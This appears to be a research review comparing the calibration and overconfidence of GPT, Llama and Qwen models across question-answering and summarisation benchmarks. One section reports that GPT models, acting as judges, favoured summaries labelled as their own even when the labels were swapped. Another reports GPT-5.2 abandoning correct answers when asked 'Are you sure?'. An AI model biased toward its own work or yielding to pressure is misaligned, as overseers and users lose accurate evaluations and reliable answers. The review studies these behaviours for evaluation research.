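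The prompt probably made the models' confidence scores more alike. It contained six worked examples with confidence scores of 25, 25, 66, 81, 87 and 91, the highest being for "Paris" as the capital of France. A model that followed these examples would rarely give a score above 91, so the study can't show which models would give extreme scores without the examples.

The percentages for all three GPT models correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 832, not 1,000, so about a sixth of their replies may be missing.

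Adding the four options raised every model's accuracy and lowered the ECE of all but two, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. Chhikara suggested that the options had inflated these two models' confidence. For GPT-4o, the numbers point the other way. Its ECE can be divided into a part from bins where confidence was too high, $O$, and a part from bins where it was too low, $U$. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so $O$ can't be larger than the share of wrong answers:

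$$U = \text{ECE} - O \ge 0.083 - 0.045 = 0.038$$

GPT-4o was right 96% of the time, and its ECE was larger than its share of wrong answers, so at least 0.038 of that ECE, nearly half, must have come from underconfidence. The model may have kept its confidence scores near the 91 in the examples. GPT-4 Turbo's ECE of 0.048 was also slightly larger than its share of wrong answers.

### Newer models on TriviaQA

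Wang and Zhang compared 24 ways of estimating a model's confidence without access to its internals. These include asking the model for a number, comparing repeated answers, examining its explanations, staging a debate between several copies of it, and combining these signals. They tested the methods with 500 questions from each question set on GPT-5 mini, two Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V3.2, but not on any Llama model.

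The table shows three of the methods on TriviaQA. In the first, the model reasoned and then stated one confidence. The second averaged the confidence over five sampled replies, grouping answers with the same meaning. The third also used five replies, but each listed several candidate answers and a "none of the above" option, with confidences that added up to 1.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE: one reply | ECE: five replies | ECE: five replies with several candidates |
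|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 48% | 0.480 | 0.222 | 0.088 |
| Qwen3 30B | 72% | 0.248 | 0.087 | 0.039 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89% | 0.067 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| GPT-5 mini | 89% | 0.051 | 0.066 | 0.059 |

The accuracies are for the first method, and they varied by only a few points between methods.

With a single reply, the smaller Qwen model's ECE was more than nine times as high as GPT-5 mini's. But mean confidence was at most 94% for GPT-5 mini and at most 96% to 97% for the other three models, so nearly all of the ECE difference on TriviaQA was again due to accuracy. With the third method, Qwen3 30B had a lower ECE than GPT-5 mini, although it still got many more questions wrong. A user able to request five replies would have had little reason to prefer the GPT model's confidence scores.

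GPT-5 mini had a clear advantage on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from more than one article. It got 62% right with an ECE of 0.118, so its mean confidence was at most 74%, about 20 points below the upper bound on its mean confidence on TriviaQA. Qwen3 30B got 35% right with an ECE of 0.582, so its mean confidence was at most 93%. GPT-5 mini lowered its confidence substantially on harder questions, while Qwen3 30B probably did so only slightly. GPT-5 mini is a reasoning model and the two Qwen models are not, which may matter more than who made them.

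The scores also differed in how well they ranked correct answers above wrong ones. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of a single stated confidence was 0.787 for GPT-5 mini, 0.737 for Qwen3 4B and 0.692 for Qwen3 30B. SelfCheckGPT, a method that looks for contradictions between the answer and other sampled replies, reversed that order, with AUROCs of 0.724 for GPT-5 mini, 0.838 for Qwen3 4B and 0.844 for Qwen3 30B. Stated confidence was therefore better than SelfCheckGPT at identifying GPT-5 mini's errors, but worse for both Qwen models. One possible reason is that GPT-5 mini repeated its mistakes more consistently.

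### A study with the opposite result

Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, proposed splitting a reply into short factual claims and giving each its own confidence. If a long answer contains three true statements and one false one, a single score can't show which one is false.

The new method is not suitable for comparing model families because it used token probability for the Llama and Qwen models but stated confidence for the GPT models. It could combine either measure with agreement among sampled replies. Its best result for GPT-4o, an ECE of 0.006 on TriviaQA, came from agreement alone.

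A simpler baseline in the same study, in which each model reasoned and stated its confidence in one reply, allows a fairer comparison. The study converted the stated confidence to a number, from 0 for "very low" through 0.7 for "high" to 1 for "very high". It tested the models on 1,500 questions from TriviaQA and half of TruthfulQA.

| Model | TriviaQA: ECE | Brier | AUROC | TruthfulQA: ECE | Brier | AUROC |
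|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.310 | 0.331 | 0.543 | 0.159 | 0.056 | 0.246 |
| GPT-4 | 0.144 | 0.279 | 0.552 | 0.269 | 0.088 | 0.539 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.164 | 0.283 | 0.658 | 0.489 | 0.246 | 0.516 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.113 | 0.293 | 0.564 | 0.499 | 0.349 | 0.161 |

On TriviaQA, Abbasli and colleagues found that GPT-4o had by far the highest ECE and that its confidence scores were the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. The high ECE conflicts with Chhikara's result of 0.071 for the same model and benchmark, and with Abbasli and colleagues' own statement that GPT-4o's stated confidence was better calibrated than that of the open models. The scale may be partly responsible, because "very high" counts as 100% confidence and the next level down, "high", counts as 70%. Abbasli and colleagues don't report accuracy, so it is not certain that the error was all overconfidence,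 though that seems likely on trivia.

On TruthfulQA the order reversed, and GPT-4o had the lowest ECE. Llama and Qwen had higher ECE probably because they were underconfident, at least given how the study marked their answers.

Let $q$ be the accuracy of the answers that share a confidence score $p$. The Brier score is the average of $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, and the average of $(p-q)^2$ is at least the square of the ECE. For Qwen2.5 7B this gives

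$$\overline{q(1-q)} \le 0.246 - 0.489^2 \approx 0.007$$

The product $q(1-q)$ is that small only if $q$ is very close to 0 or 1, so at nearly every level of confidence the answers were almost all wrong or almost all right. The study also reports the average error rate as a researcher accepts more and more answers, starting with the most confident. On TruthfulQA this average was never above 0.007 in the results reported, so the study must have marked almost every answer as right.

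If nearly all answers were marked correct, an ECE of about 0.49 or 0.50 means that Qwen and Llama averaged only about 50% confidence. By the same reasoning, GPT-4 averaged about 73% and GPT-4o about 84%. Based on those marks, the GPT models' higher stated confidence was justified.

The TruthfulQA marks are hard to believe. On a multiple-choice version of the benchmark, Shen measured an accuracy of 51% for Llama 3.1 8B and 69% for Qwen2.5 7B. If the marking was too lenient, the TruthfulQA results are weak evidence about which family is more overconfident. They are also weak evidence for Abbasli and colleagues' explanation that GPT-4o confidently produced false answers on this benchmark.

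The older results from Tian and colleagues, in which GPT-4 and Llama 2 had similar, high ECEs on TruthfulQA, are more useful here.

### GSM8K and confidence before answering

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* compares gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, with Qwen3 8B on GSM8K. It found a lower ECE for gpt-oss-20b on all seven of its question sets. It also reports Brier scores, which differ from the usual kind in two ways.

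First, the researchers asked for confidence before the model had answered. The prompt gave the question and asked how likely the model was to answer it correctly. Second, they did not compare the confidence with a single answer. They sampled 100 answers to each question and used the share that were right, $\mu_i$, as an estimate of the model's true chance of success:

$$\text{Brier}_{\text{capability}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - \mu_i)^2$$

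Here $s_i$ is the stated confidence on question $i$. A model that solves a problem in 70 of 100 attempts and states 70% confidence gets a perfect score of 0. Its ordinary Brier score would be 0.09 when the answer was right and 0.49 when it was wrong, or 0.21 on average. In general, the ordinary score is higher by the average of $\mu_i(1-\mu_i)$, so the two kinds of score are not comparable without a correction. On TriviaQA, for example, gpt-oss-20b scored 0.120 and Qwen3 8B scored 0.246, which correspond to ordinary Brier scores of about 0.19 and 0.29.

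The published figures also make it possible to work out how each model would have scored if it had stated 100% every time. The paper gives the expected score $R$ of a random number between 0 and 1, which is $\tfrac{1}{3} - \bar\mu + \overline{\mu^2}$, where $\bar\mu$ is the model's accuracy. It follows that

$$\text{score for always stating 100\%} = 1 - 2\bar\mu + \overline{\mu^2} = R + \tfrac{2}{3} - \bar\mu$$

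A model that states the same confidence for every question scores best when that confidence equals its accuracy, which gives a score of $\overline{\mu^2} - \bar\mu^2$. A model has to beat this score to show that its confidence contains useful information about individual questions.

| Benchmark and model | Accuracy | Score for stated confidence | Always 100% | Best single number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
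| TriviaQA, gpt-oss-20b | 65.1% | 0.120 | 0.280 | 0.158 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3 8B | 60.4% | 0.246 | 0.349 | 0.192 |
| MMLU, gpt-oss-20b | 84.4% | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.100 |
| MMLU, Qwen3 8B | 79.4% | 0.126 | 0.159 | 0.117 |
| GSM8K, gpt-oss-20b | 95.8% | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3 8B | 93.6% | 0.046 | 0.045 | 0.041 |

On GSM8K, Qwen3 8B scored 0.0455, the same as if it had stated 100% confidence every time, and it may well have done almost exactly that. The OpenAI model did only slightly better than constant certainty would have. Both models solved nearly all the problems, so their penalties were small.

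The two models differ more clearly on TriviaQA and MMLU. On both, gpt-oss-20b scored better than it would have by giving the best single confidence number for every question, so its confidence varied usefully from question to question. Qwen3 8B scored worse than its best single number on both, although better than if it had always claimed to be certain. Accuracy alone can't explain this difference, since each model's baselines are based on its own results. This is fairly good evidence that gpt-oss-20b estimated its chances of being right better than Qwen3 8B did.

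However, the researchers ran Qwen3 8B without its reasoning mode to save computing time, while gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model with more than twice as many parameters. Qwen3 8B's lead on TriviaQA also shrank from 0.126 to 0.075 when the researchers made sampling less random by reducing each model's temperature to a quarter of the recommended setting. The score rose from 0.120 to 0.186 for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 0.246 to 0.261 for Qwen3 8B.

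### How the benchmark affects the comparison

If two models always state 98% confidence, and one gets 97% of GSM8K right and the other 94%, their overconfidence gaps are 1 and 4 points. On a benchmark where they get 70% and 40% right, the same stated confidence produces gaps of 28 and 58 points. GSM8K can still show which models give extreme confidence scores, but for recent models it is nearly useless for showing which of those scores are unjustified. It was more useful in Xiong and colleagues' tests of older models, which made many more mistakes when they had to answer without writing out any working.

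TruthfulQA has the opposite problem. It targets misconceptions that a model trained on human writing has probably seen many times, so the model may readily give the wrong answer and state high confidence in it. In Tian and colleagues' results, GPT-4's ECE was more than ten times as high on TruthfulQA as on TriviaQA with the same prompt. GPT-4 would have appeared well calibrated in a study that used only TriviaQA and badly overconfident in one that used only TruthfulQA.

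Even two sets of short factual questions can give very different results. Chhikara also tested the models on SimpleQA, which is much harder than TriviaQA. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 90% on TriviaQA to 35% on SimpleQA, and its ECE rose from 0.071 to 0.450. The hard-easy effect partly explains the rise in ECE.

Multiple-choice options reduce a model's measured overconfidence because some of its guesses will be right. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers, guesses the rest, and always states 90% confidence. If it has to answer in its own words and all its guesses are wrong, its overconfidence gap is 30 points. With the ten options of a typical MMLU-Pro question, lucky guesses raise its accuracy to 64% and reduce the gap to 26 points. With four options, as in MMLU, its accuracy is 70% and the gap is 20 points.

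When Chhikara added answer options to TriviaQA questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 81.4%, and guessing would account for the whole improvement. Accuracy for Qwen's QwQ-32B rose from 75.0% to 88.1%, more than guessing would predict, so the options probably also helped it recognise answers it had failed to recall. The two models had nearly the same ECE without options, but because of this difference, Llama's ECE was more than twice as high as QwQ's with them. Comparisons between the two families therefore depend on question format as well as content.

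Results also depend on the mix of subjects. On MMLU-Pro, Tao and colleagues found that the wording of replies separated right from wrong answers better in maths, physics, biology and health than in law, history, philosophy and psychology. The average AUROC was over 10% higher in the first group. Studies that draw small samples from different MMLU subjects could therefore disagree about the same model.

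Free-form answers can also be marked incorrectly. Tian and colleagues used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 to mark answers because exact matching would have counted too many correct ones as wrong. If a model is right 90% of the time and the marker rejects one in twenty of its right answers, its measured accuracy falls to 85.5% and its overconfidence gap grows by 4.5 points, which is more than several of the differences between model families in this section.

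A language model that marks answers can also be too lenient. When Chhikara let each model mark its own answers on SimpleQA, Llama 3 8B's measured accuracy rose from 4.8% to 9.3%, while GPT-4o's rose only from 35.1% to 36.8%. Chhikara therefore used GPT-4o mini to mark every model's answers and had three people check a sample of 100 replies, which showed substantial agreement. Wang and Zhang also used a GPT model as the marker, so GPT models did the marking in all three of these studies. If they give higher marks to answers written in the style of their own family, they would make GPT models look less overconfident than they are. The studies' results don't settle whether that happened.

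### Which family was more overconfident

The table lists the main comparisons and the older results on TruthfulQA and GSM8K. The figures are in the same order as the models, and lower is better. Where possible, the models from each study have similar accuracy.

| Benchmark | Study | Models | Measure | More overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Tao and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen3 235B | ECE: 0.208, 0.165, 0.193 | GPT, slightly |
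| MMLU-Pro | Tao and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 8B | ECE: 0.286, 0.282, 0.320 | Qwen, slightly |
| MMLU | *On Calibration of Large Language Models* | gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 8B | Capability Brier: 0.080, 0.126 | Probably Qwen |
| TriviaQA | Chhikara | GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 70B | ECE: 0.104, 0.070 | GPT, slightly |
| TriviaQA | Chhikara | Llama 3.1 8B, QwQ-32B | ECE: 0.153, 0.158 | Neither |
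| TriviaQA | Wang and Zhang | GPT-5 mini, Qwen3 30B | ECE: 0.051, 0.248 | Qwen, mainly through lower accuracy |
| TriviaQA | Abbasli and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | ECE: 0.310, 0.113, 0.164 | Probably GPT |
| TriviaQA | *On Calibration of Large Language Models* | gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 8B | Capability Brier: 0.120, 0.246 | Probably Qwen |
| TruthfulQA | Abbasli and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | ECE: 0.159, 0.499, 0.489 | Unclear, since all may be underconfident |
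| TruthfulQA | Tian and colleagues | GPT-4, Llama 2 70B | ECE: 0.350, 0.386 | Llama, slightly |
| GSM8K | Xiong and colleagues | GPT-4, Llama 2 70B | ECE: 0.310, 0.718 | Llama |
| GSM8K | *On Calibration of Large Language Models* | gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 8B | Capability Brier: 0.025, 0.046 | Qwen, very slightly |

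## Confidence and certainty in summarisation

There is much less evidence about summaries than about answers to questions. Few researchers have asked GPT, Llama or Qwen models how good their own summaries are, and summaries are also harder to mark. The most recent comparison of the three families instead measured how often a model makes a text sound more or less certain when rewriting it.

### Why a summary is hard to score

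A summary can be partly right because it makes several claims, whereas a trivia answer usually makes only one. It can also be faithful, meaning that the source supports everything in it, and still leave out the main point. It also has no single correct wording. *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse was pursued by the kitty", which mean the same thing but share few words.

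As Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, a single confidence score for a long text is ambiguous. A score of 90% could mean a 90% chance that the whole text is right, or certainty that 90% of it is right. Suppose a model summarises a report of a council meeting and states 90% confidence in this summary:

> The council approved a new bridge on Tuesday. The bridge will cost £12 million. Work will start in March.

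The report gave the cost as £21 million, but the other two sentences are right. How overconfident the model was depends on what the 90% describes:

| Meaning of the 90% | Outcome | Overconfidence gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the whole summary is right | Wrong | 90 points | 0.81 |
| Chance that each claim is right | 2 of 3 right | 23 points | 0.28 |
| Share of the summary that is right | 67% | 23 points | 0.05 |

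The difference between the accuracy of individual claims and of whole summaries grows with length. If each claim has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a summary with three claims has a 73% chance of containing no errors, and one with ten claims has a 35% chance. If a model's stated confidence is 90% for every claim and every summary, it is perfectly calibrated on the claims but overconfident by 17 points on the three-claim summary and 55 points on the ten-claim summary. If researchers score whole summaries, models that write longer ones will tend to look more overconfident.

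Zhang, Yang and colleagues, in *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, break long responses into small claims and measure calibration on those, an approach similar to that of Abbasli and colleagues. But this method doesn't penalise omissions. A summary of a council meeting that makes three correct claims about a bridge is still poor if it leaves out the main news, that the council voted to close a school.

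Liu, Brahma and Henao (2026), in *Calibrating Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Summarization*, keep separate scores for completeness, conciseness and faithfulness. For each, they define calibration in a way that allows partial success:

$$E[T \mid Y = p] = p$$

Here $Y$ is the predicted score and $T$ is the score the summary gets. If the predictions are well calibrated, summaries with a predicted completeness of 0.85 have an average completeness of 0.85. However, $T$ comes from another automatic evaluator, so good calibration only means that the predictions match that evaluator's scores on average, whether or not those scores are right.

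### Judges who disagree

The share of summaries found to be problematic can depend heavily on the judge. *Confidence Is Not Probability* (2026) used four open-weight models (Qwen2.5 14B, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Microsoft's Phi-4) to write 2,000 summaries of hospital records. OpenAI's Codex-GPT-5 labelled 93.4% of the summaries it reviewed as problematic, while Phi-4, which also served as a judge, labelled only 10.5% as problematic. Two physicians reviewed 200 summaries, and the figure from their labels was 59.5%.

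If a model had stated 80% confidence that each summary was free of problems, it would be about 10 points underconfident when measured against Phi-4's labels, 40 points overconfident against the physicians' labels, and 73 points overconfident against Codex-GPT-5's.

The researchers measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa for pairs of judges ranged from 0.009 to 0.151. These values are low partly because some judges were stricter than others. If one judge calls 93.4% of a set of summaries problematic and another calls 10.5% of them problematic, their kappa can't exceed about 0.02, even if they agree on which summaries are worst.

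Measured accuracy also depends on which summaries count as right. Each physician found only one summary in 200 fully trustworthy, so accuracy would be 0.5% if only those counted, and about 40% if every summary not labelled problematic did.

The confidence scores in this study came from a separate system, not from the models' own statements. The system was trained to predict reliability from 26 features, such as how much of the record a summary covered and whether its numbers were accurate. Its AUROC was 0.846 against Codex-GPT-5's labels but only 0.695 against the physicians'. Token probability alone had an AUROC of 0.583. These results are useful for deciding how to check summaries, but they don't show whether Qwen or Llama is more overconfident.

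### Confidence estimated from outside

An earlier study, Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, also estimated confidence from outside the model. It used articles from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and the method had three steps:

1. The researchers generated several summaries of each article. For some, they first altered the article, for example by translating it into French and back, reordering sentences or removing common words.
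2. They measured how much the summaries varied in meaning and wording. They also checked whether one part of a summary contradicted another.
3. They trained a simple statistical model to predict from these measurements whether the original summary was correct. The predicted probability was the confidence score.

The summaries came from BART and Pegasus, two older models that do well at summarisation. Pegasus had an AUROC of 0.77 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.73 on XSum, while BART had 0.57 on both. Pegasus also had a much lower ECE, at 0.07 and 0.09, compared with 0.19 and 0.20 for BART. Pedapati and colleagues used GPT-4 only for question answering, so their summarisation results are not evidence about GPT's confidence.

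Their test of correctness was also rough. They counted a summary as correct if its ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, was above 0.3. This can penalise a good summary for using different words. Huang and colleagues cite research in which people preferred language models' summaries to the reference summaries in CNN/DailyMail, so a better summary might look less like the reference.

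### Models rating their own summaries

Three studies from 2024 came closer to measuring models' confidence in their own summaries. None tested a Qwen model or asked for a numerical probability that a summary was right, so they don't give an overconfidence gap that can be compared across GPT, Llama and Qwen.

Huang and colleagues used 100 CNN/DailyMail articles to test GPT-3.5, two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna. Each model rated each of its own summaries ten times on a scale from 0 to 5. If seven of the ten ratings were 4, that counted as 70% confidence that the summary deserved a 4. GPT-4 then graded the summaries on the same scale. The researchers calculated an expected calibration error (ECE) for each grade and averaged them, giving more weight to common grades.

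The average error across the five models was 0.152, compared with 0.785 when the models only judged whether the summary was right or wrong. But this improvement says little about self-knowledge, because GPT-4 gave most of the summaries the same grade. One baseline put nearly all its confidence on a grade of 0, which the summaries almost never received. In that case, the error is approximately

$$\sum_s p_s^2$$

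where $p_s$ is the share of summaries with grade $s$. The baseline's error was 0.772, which implies that about 87% of the summaries had the same grade. Huang and colleagues report that most scores were around 0.8, or 4 out of 5. A model that rated every summary 4 would have had an error of about 0.13, slightly better than the models' average.

The models' ratings correlated only weakly with GPT-4's grades (0.19 on average), so they were little help in finding the weaker summaries. The correlation was 0.195 for Llama 2 13B and 0.064 for the 70B version, but with 100 articles that difference could easily be due to chance.

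Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, provide some evidence that GPT models favour their own work more than Llama favours its own. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B to rate summaries of 2,000 articles on a scale of 1 to 5. The summaries came from the three models and from people. The GPT models tended to favour their own summaries, while Llama 2 gave similar ratings whatever the source.

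The researchers did not collect human ratings, so they could not rule out that the GPT models' summaries were better. But a second test makes quality a less likely explanation. The researchers showed the models pairs of XSum summaries, each labelled with its source. When they swapped the labels, both GPT models switched to favouring the summary falsely labelled as their own. Llama 2 showed no clear effect. Its choices in pairwise tests depended heavily on the order of the summaries, and 89% reversed when the researchers swapped it, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5 and 25% for GPT-4.

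He and colleagues tested another form of self-rating with Llama 2, the probability it assigned to its own output being true. They checked how well this probability ranked email summaries by quality, as judged by 31 automatic measures. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than random, Llama 2 averaged −0.126, which is worse than random.

SummaC and one version of UniEval both assess whether a summary is factually consistent, but Llama 2's self-rating ranked first of six confidence methods under SummaC (0.100) and last under UniEval (−0.379). Self-rating requires access to a model's internal probabilities, so He and colleagues could not use it to compare Llama 2 with GPT-3.5.

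### Changing how certain a text sounds

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested all three families, but it measured the certainty expressed about the source's claims rather than the model's confidence in its own work. If a study reports that a drug may cause headaches and a model writes that it does, the model has raised the certainty of the claim. The model could still give its summary a low confidence rating. The paper calls such an increase "overconfidence", but it is not a gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The researchers also asked the models whether they believed the scientific claims, and found no meaningful correlation between those beliefs and the changes in certainty.

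The main tests used 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. The models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the scientific findings as newspaper copy and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. GPT-5.4 mini then judged whether the original or the new version sounded more certain, without being told which was which. It judged each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as ties.

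Certainty distortion is the share of sentences whose certainty changed in either direction:

$$\text{CD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\delta_i \neq 0]$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change in certainty for sentence $i$, and the bracket is 1 if the certainty changed and 0 if not. The last two columns of the table show the number of increases per decrease.

| Model | Science: paraphrase | Science: news | X-ray: paraphrase | X-ray: simplified | Increases per decrease: science | Increases per decrease: X-ray |
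|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

GPT-5.4 nano had the lowest average distortion, at 30.0%, compared with 37.5% for Qwen and 49.4% for Llama. On the scientific findings, GPT lowered certainty slightly more often than it raised it, while Qwen raised it twice as often as it lowered it. On the X-ray reports, GPT raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, but this ratio makes it look more overconfident than it was, because it rarely lowered certainty. It raised the certainty of about 14% of the X-ray sentences, compared with 16% for Qwen and 12% for Llama.

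Most of the changes were slight. Counting only clear differences in the news task reduced distortion to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Together, instructions to preserve meaning, invent nothing and keep the original level of certainty cut average distortion in that task from 64.3% to 41.9%, and increases in certainty no longer clearly outnumbered decreases.

Larger GPT models did not consistently distort certainty less. GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest distortion of all the models in both tasks used to compare sizes, at 39.5% for news and 11.1% for paraphrasing X-ray sentences, compared with 46.1% and 19.0% for the full GPT-5.4. In the news task, GPT-5.4 mini lowered certainty more often than it raised it (24.4% against 15.1%).

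GPT-5.4 mini was also the judge, so it might have favoured its own writing. To check its judgments, Belem and colleagues had 129 people compare 240 pairs of texts. The model agreed with the consensus better than the average person did (a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34). They also repeated the measurements with an older classifier that was not a GPT model. GPT-5.4 mini again had a lower rate than nano in the news task, but by only 1.5 points (27.2% against 28.7%), which could be due to chance.

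Results from the older classifier also support GPT-5.4 nano's advantage over Llama, which had a rate of 39.3% in the news task and 33.2% when paraphrasing scientific findings. The advantage over Qwen is less certain, because Qwen's rate was higher than nano's for news, at 32.8%, but slightly lower for paraphrasing, at 24.7% against 26.4%. Belem and colleagues found that the classifier often missed small changes in certainty, so it is a weak check on either comparison.

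In the only part of the study that involved summarising, Belem and colleagues gave the models 500 academic abstracts and a task meant to resemble writing a literature review. The judge matched claims in each abstract with claims in the model's text, then compared their certainty. Certainty changed in 15.0% of matched claims for GPT-5.4 nano, 15.8% for Llama and 18.4% for Qwen. GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty 3.1 times as often as it lowered it, Llama 3.6 times and Qwen 6.3 times. This is some evidence that GPT models are not more prone than the others to overstate what a source says, but the researchers have not yet validated the matching method against human judgments.

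## GPT-5 and later OpenAI models

OpenAI's newer models don't seem to give near-maximum confidence as uniformly as GPT-4 and GPT-4o did in some studies. In two tests from 2026, the average stated confidence of GPT-5 models was at most about 90%. OpenAI's o3 had already stated fairly low confidence on the life-expectancy questions. The 2026 tests are less useful for comparing GPT with Llama and Qwen, because one included neither family and the other included a single Llama model.

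### Confidence on four kinds of question

For *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues used four kinds of questions, with fifty of each. They kept the questions private so that models could not train on them.

- **Spatial reasoning:** where a marble ends up if someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over onto a table.
- **Precise arithmetic:** multiplying one decimal digit of a square root by another square root, then rounding.
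- **Word lookup:** the fifth word of a particular chapter of a Harry Potter book.
- **Unknowable facts:** the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

Fifteen models each answered all 200 questions three times. Three of the fifteen were GPT-5 at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The last column of the table gives the best Brier score each model could have got by stating the same confidence for every answer, which is $a(1-a)$ for a model with accuracy $a$.

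| Model | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE | Best single number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Human tester | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.121 | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.188 |
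| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.247 |

All the GPT-5 models did much better than they would have by giving the same confidence for every answer, so the differences in their confidence were informative. A model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its ECE, which means none of them averaged more than about 83%.

These questions made the task easier, though, because nearly all the models were good at the arithmetic, and a question about a kiosk in Madrid can obviously only be answered with a guess. A model could get a good Brier score by reporting high confidence on arithmetic and low confidence on questions like the kiosk one, even if its confidence was no lower on the arithmetic answers it got wrong.

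On the unknowable questions, the stronger models were underconfident. Their stated confidence tended to be 25%, but their accuracy was far higher. The prompt may have caused this, because it gave 25 as the number for a random guess among four options.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the most overconfident model, and nearly all its scores were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, so two models from the same company and generation were much further apart than any two GPT-5 models.

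The human baseline comes from a single volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer's published accuracy of 70.5% also doesn't match the figures for the four kinds of question, which average 66%.

### Reasoning effort and refusals

GPT-5 had a better Brier score at standard and high effort than at low effort, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues concluded that more reasoning generally improves calibration. The evidence for this is fairly weak. High effort did no better than standard effort, and lower accuracy at low effort explains perhaps a third of the difference in Brier scores. ECE, which measures calibration more directly, was only slightly higher at low effort (0.078) than at standard effort (0.067). That difference could easily be due to chance, since ECE at low effort had a standard deviation of 0.027 between runs.

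Refusals complicate the results for OpenAI's models in particular. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer 18.7% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 12.2%, compared with 2% to 4% for the full GPT-5 and none for the Claude models. Most refusals came on the word-lookup questions, usually because the model declined to reproduce copyrighted text, so a refusal is poor evidence that the model was unsure.

The researchers count a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, which gives it an expected Brier score of 0.1875. However, the published accuracies seem to leave refusals out. With 200 questions and three runs, each accuracy should match a whole number of correct answers out of 600. This is true of all eight models that never refused, but only two of the seven that did. GPT-5 Mini's 72.1%, for example, doesn't match any whole number out of 600, but it does match 380 correct out of the 527 questions it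 answered.

If the Brier scores also exclude refusals, applying the rule would raise GPT-5 Nano's score from 0.133 to about 0.143 and GPT-5 Mini's from 0.131 to 0.138. The full GPT-5's scores would rise by less than 0.003. These corrections are small, but the rule can't measure how confident the models would have been if they had answered. If GPT-5 Nano had stated 90% confidence on every question it refused and got a quarter of them right, its Brier score would have been about 0.22, worse than the score for random guessing with 25% confidence.

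### Challenging an answer

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, tested whether models stand by their answers. They gave GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Scout, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro 200 maths and reasoning questions from LiveBench, a benchmark designed to limit overlap with training data. After each answer, they tried three follow-ups in separate conversations:

1. "Are you sure?"
2. "You are wrong!"
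3. A request to rate confidence in the answer from 1 to 100.

For the third follow-up, a model gained its stated confidence in points if the answer was right and lost the same number if it was wrong. With confidence $x_i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{200}\sum_{i=1}^{200} x_i\,(2y_i - 1)$$

| Model | Right at first | Right after "Are you sure?" | Right after "You are wrong!" | Confidence score | Score for always stating 100 |
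|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 | 42.7 | 33.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 | 39.4 | 31.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 | −8.9 | −27.0 |

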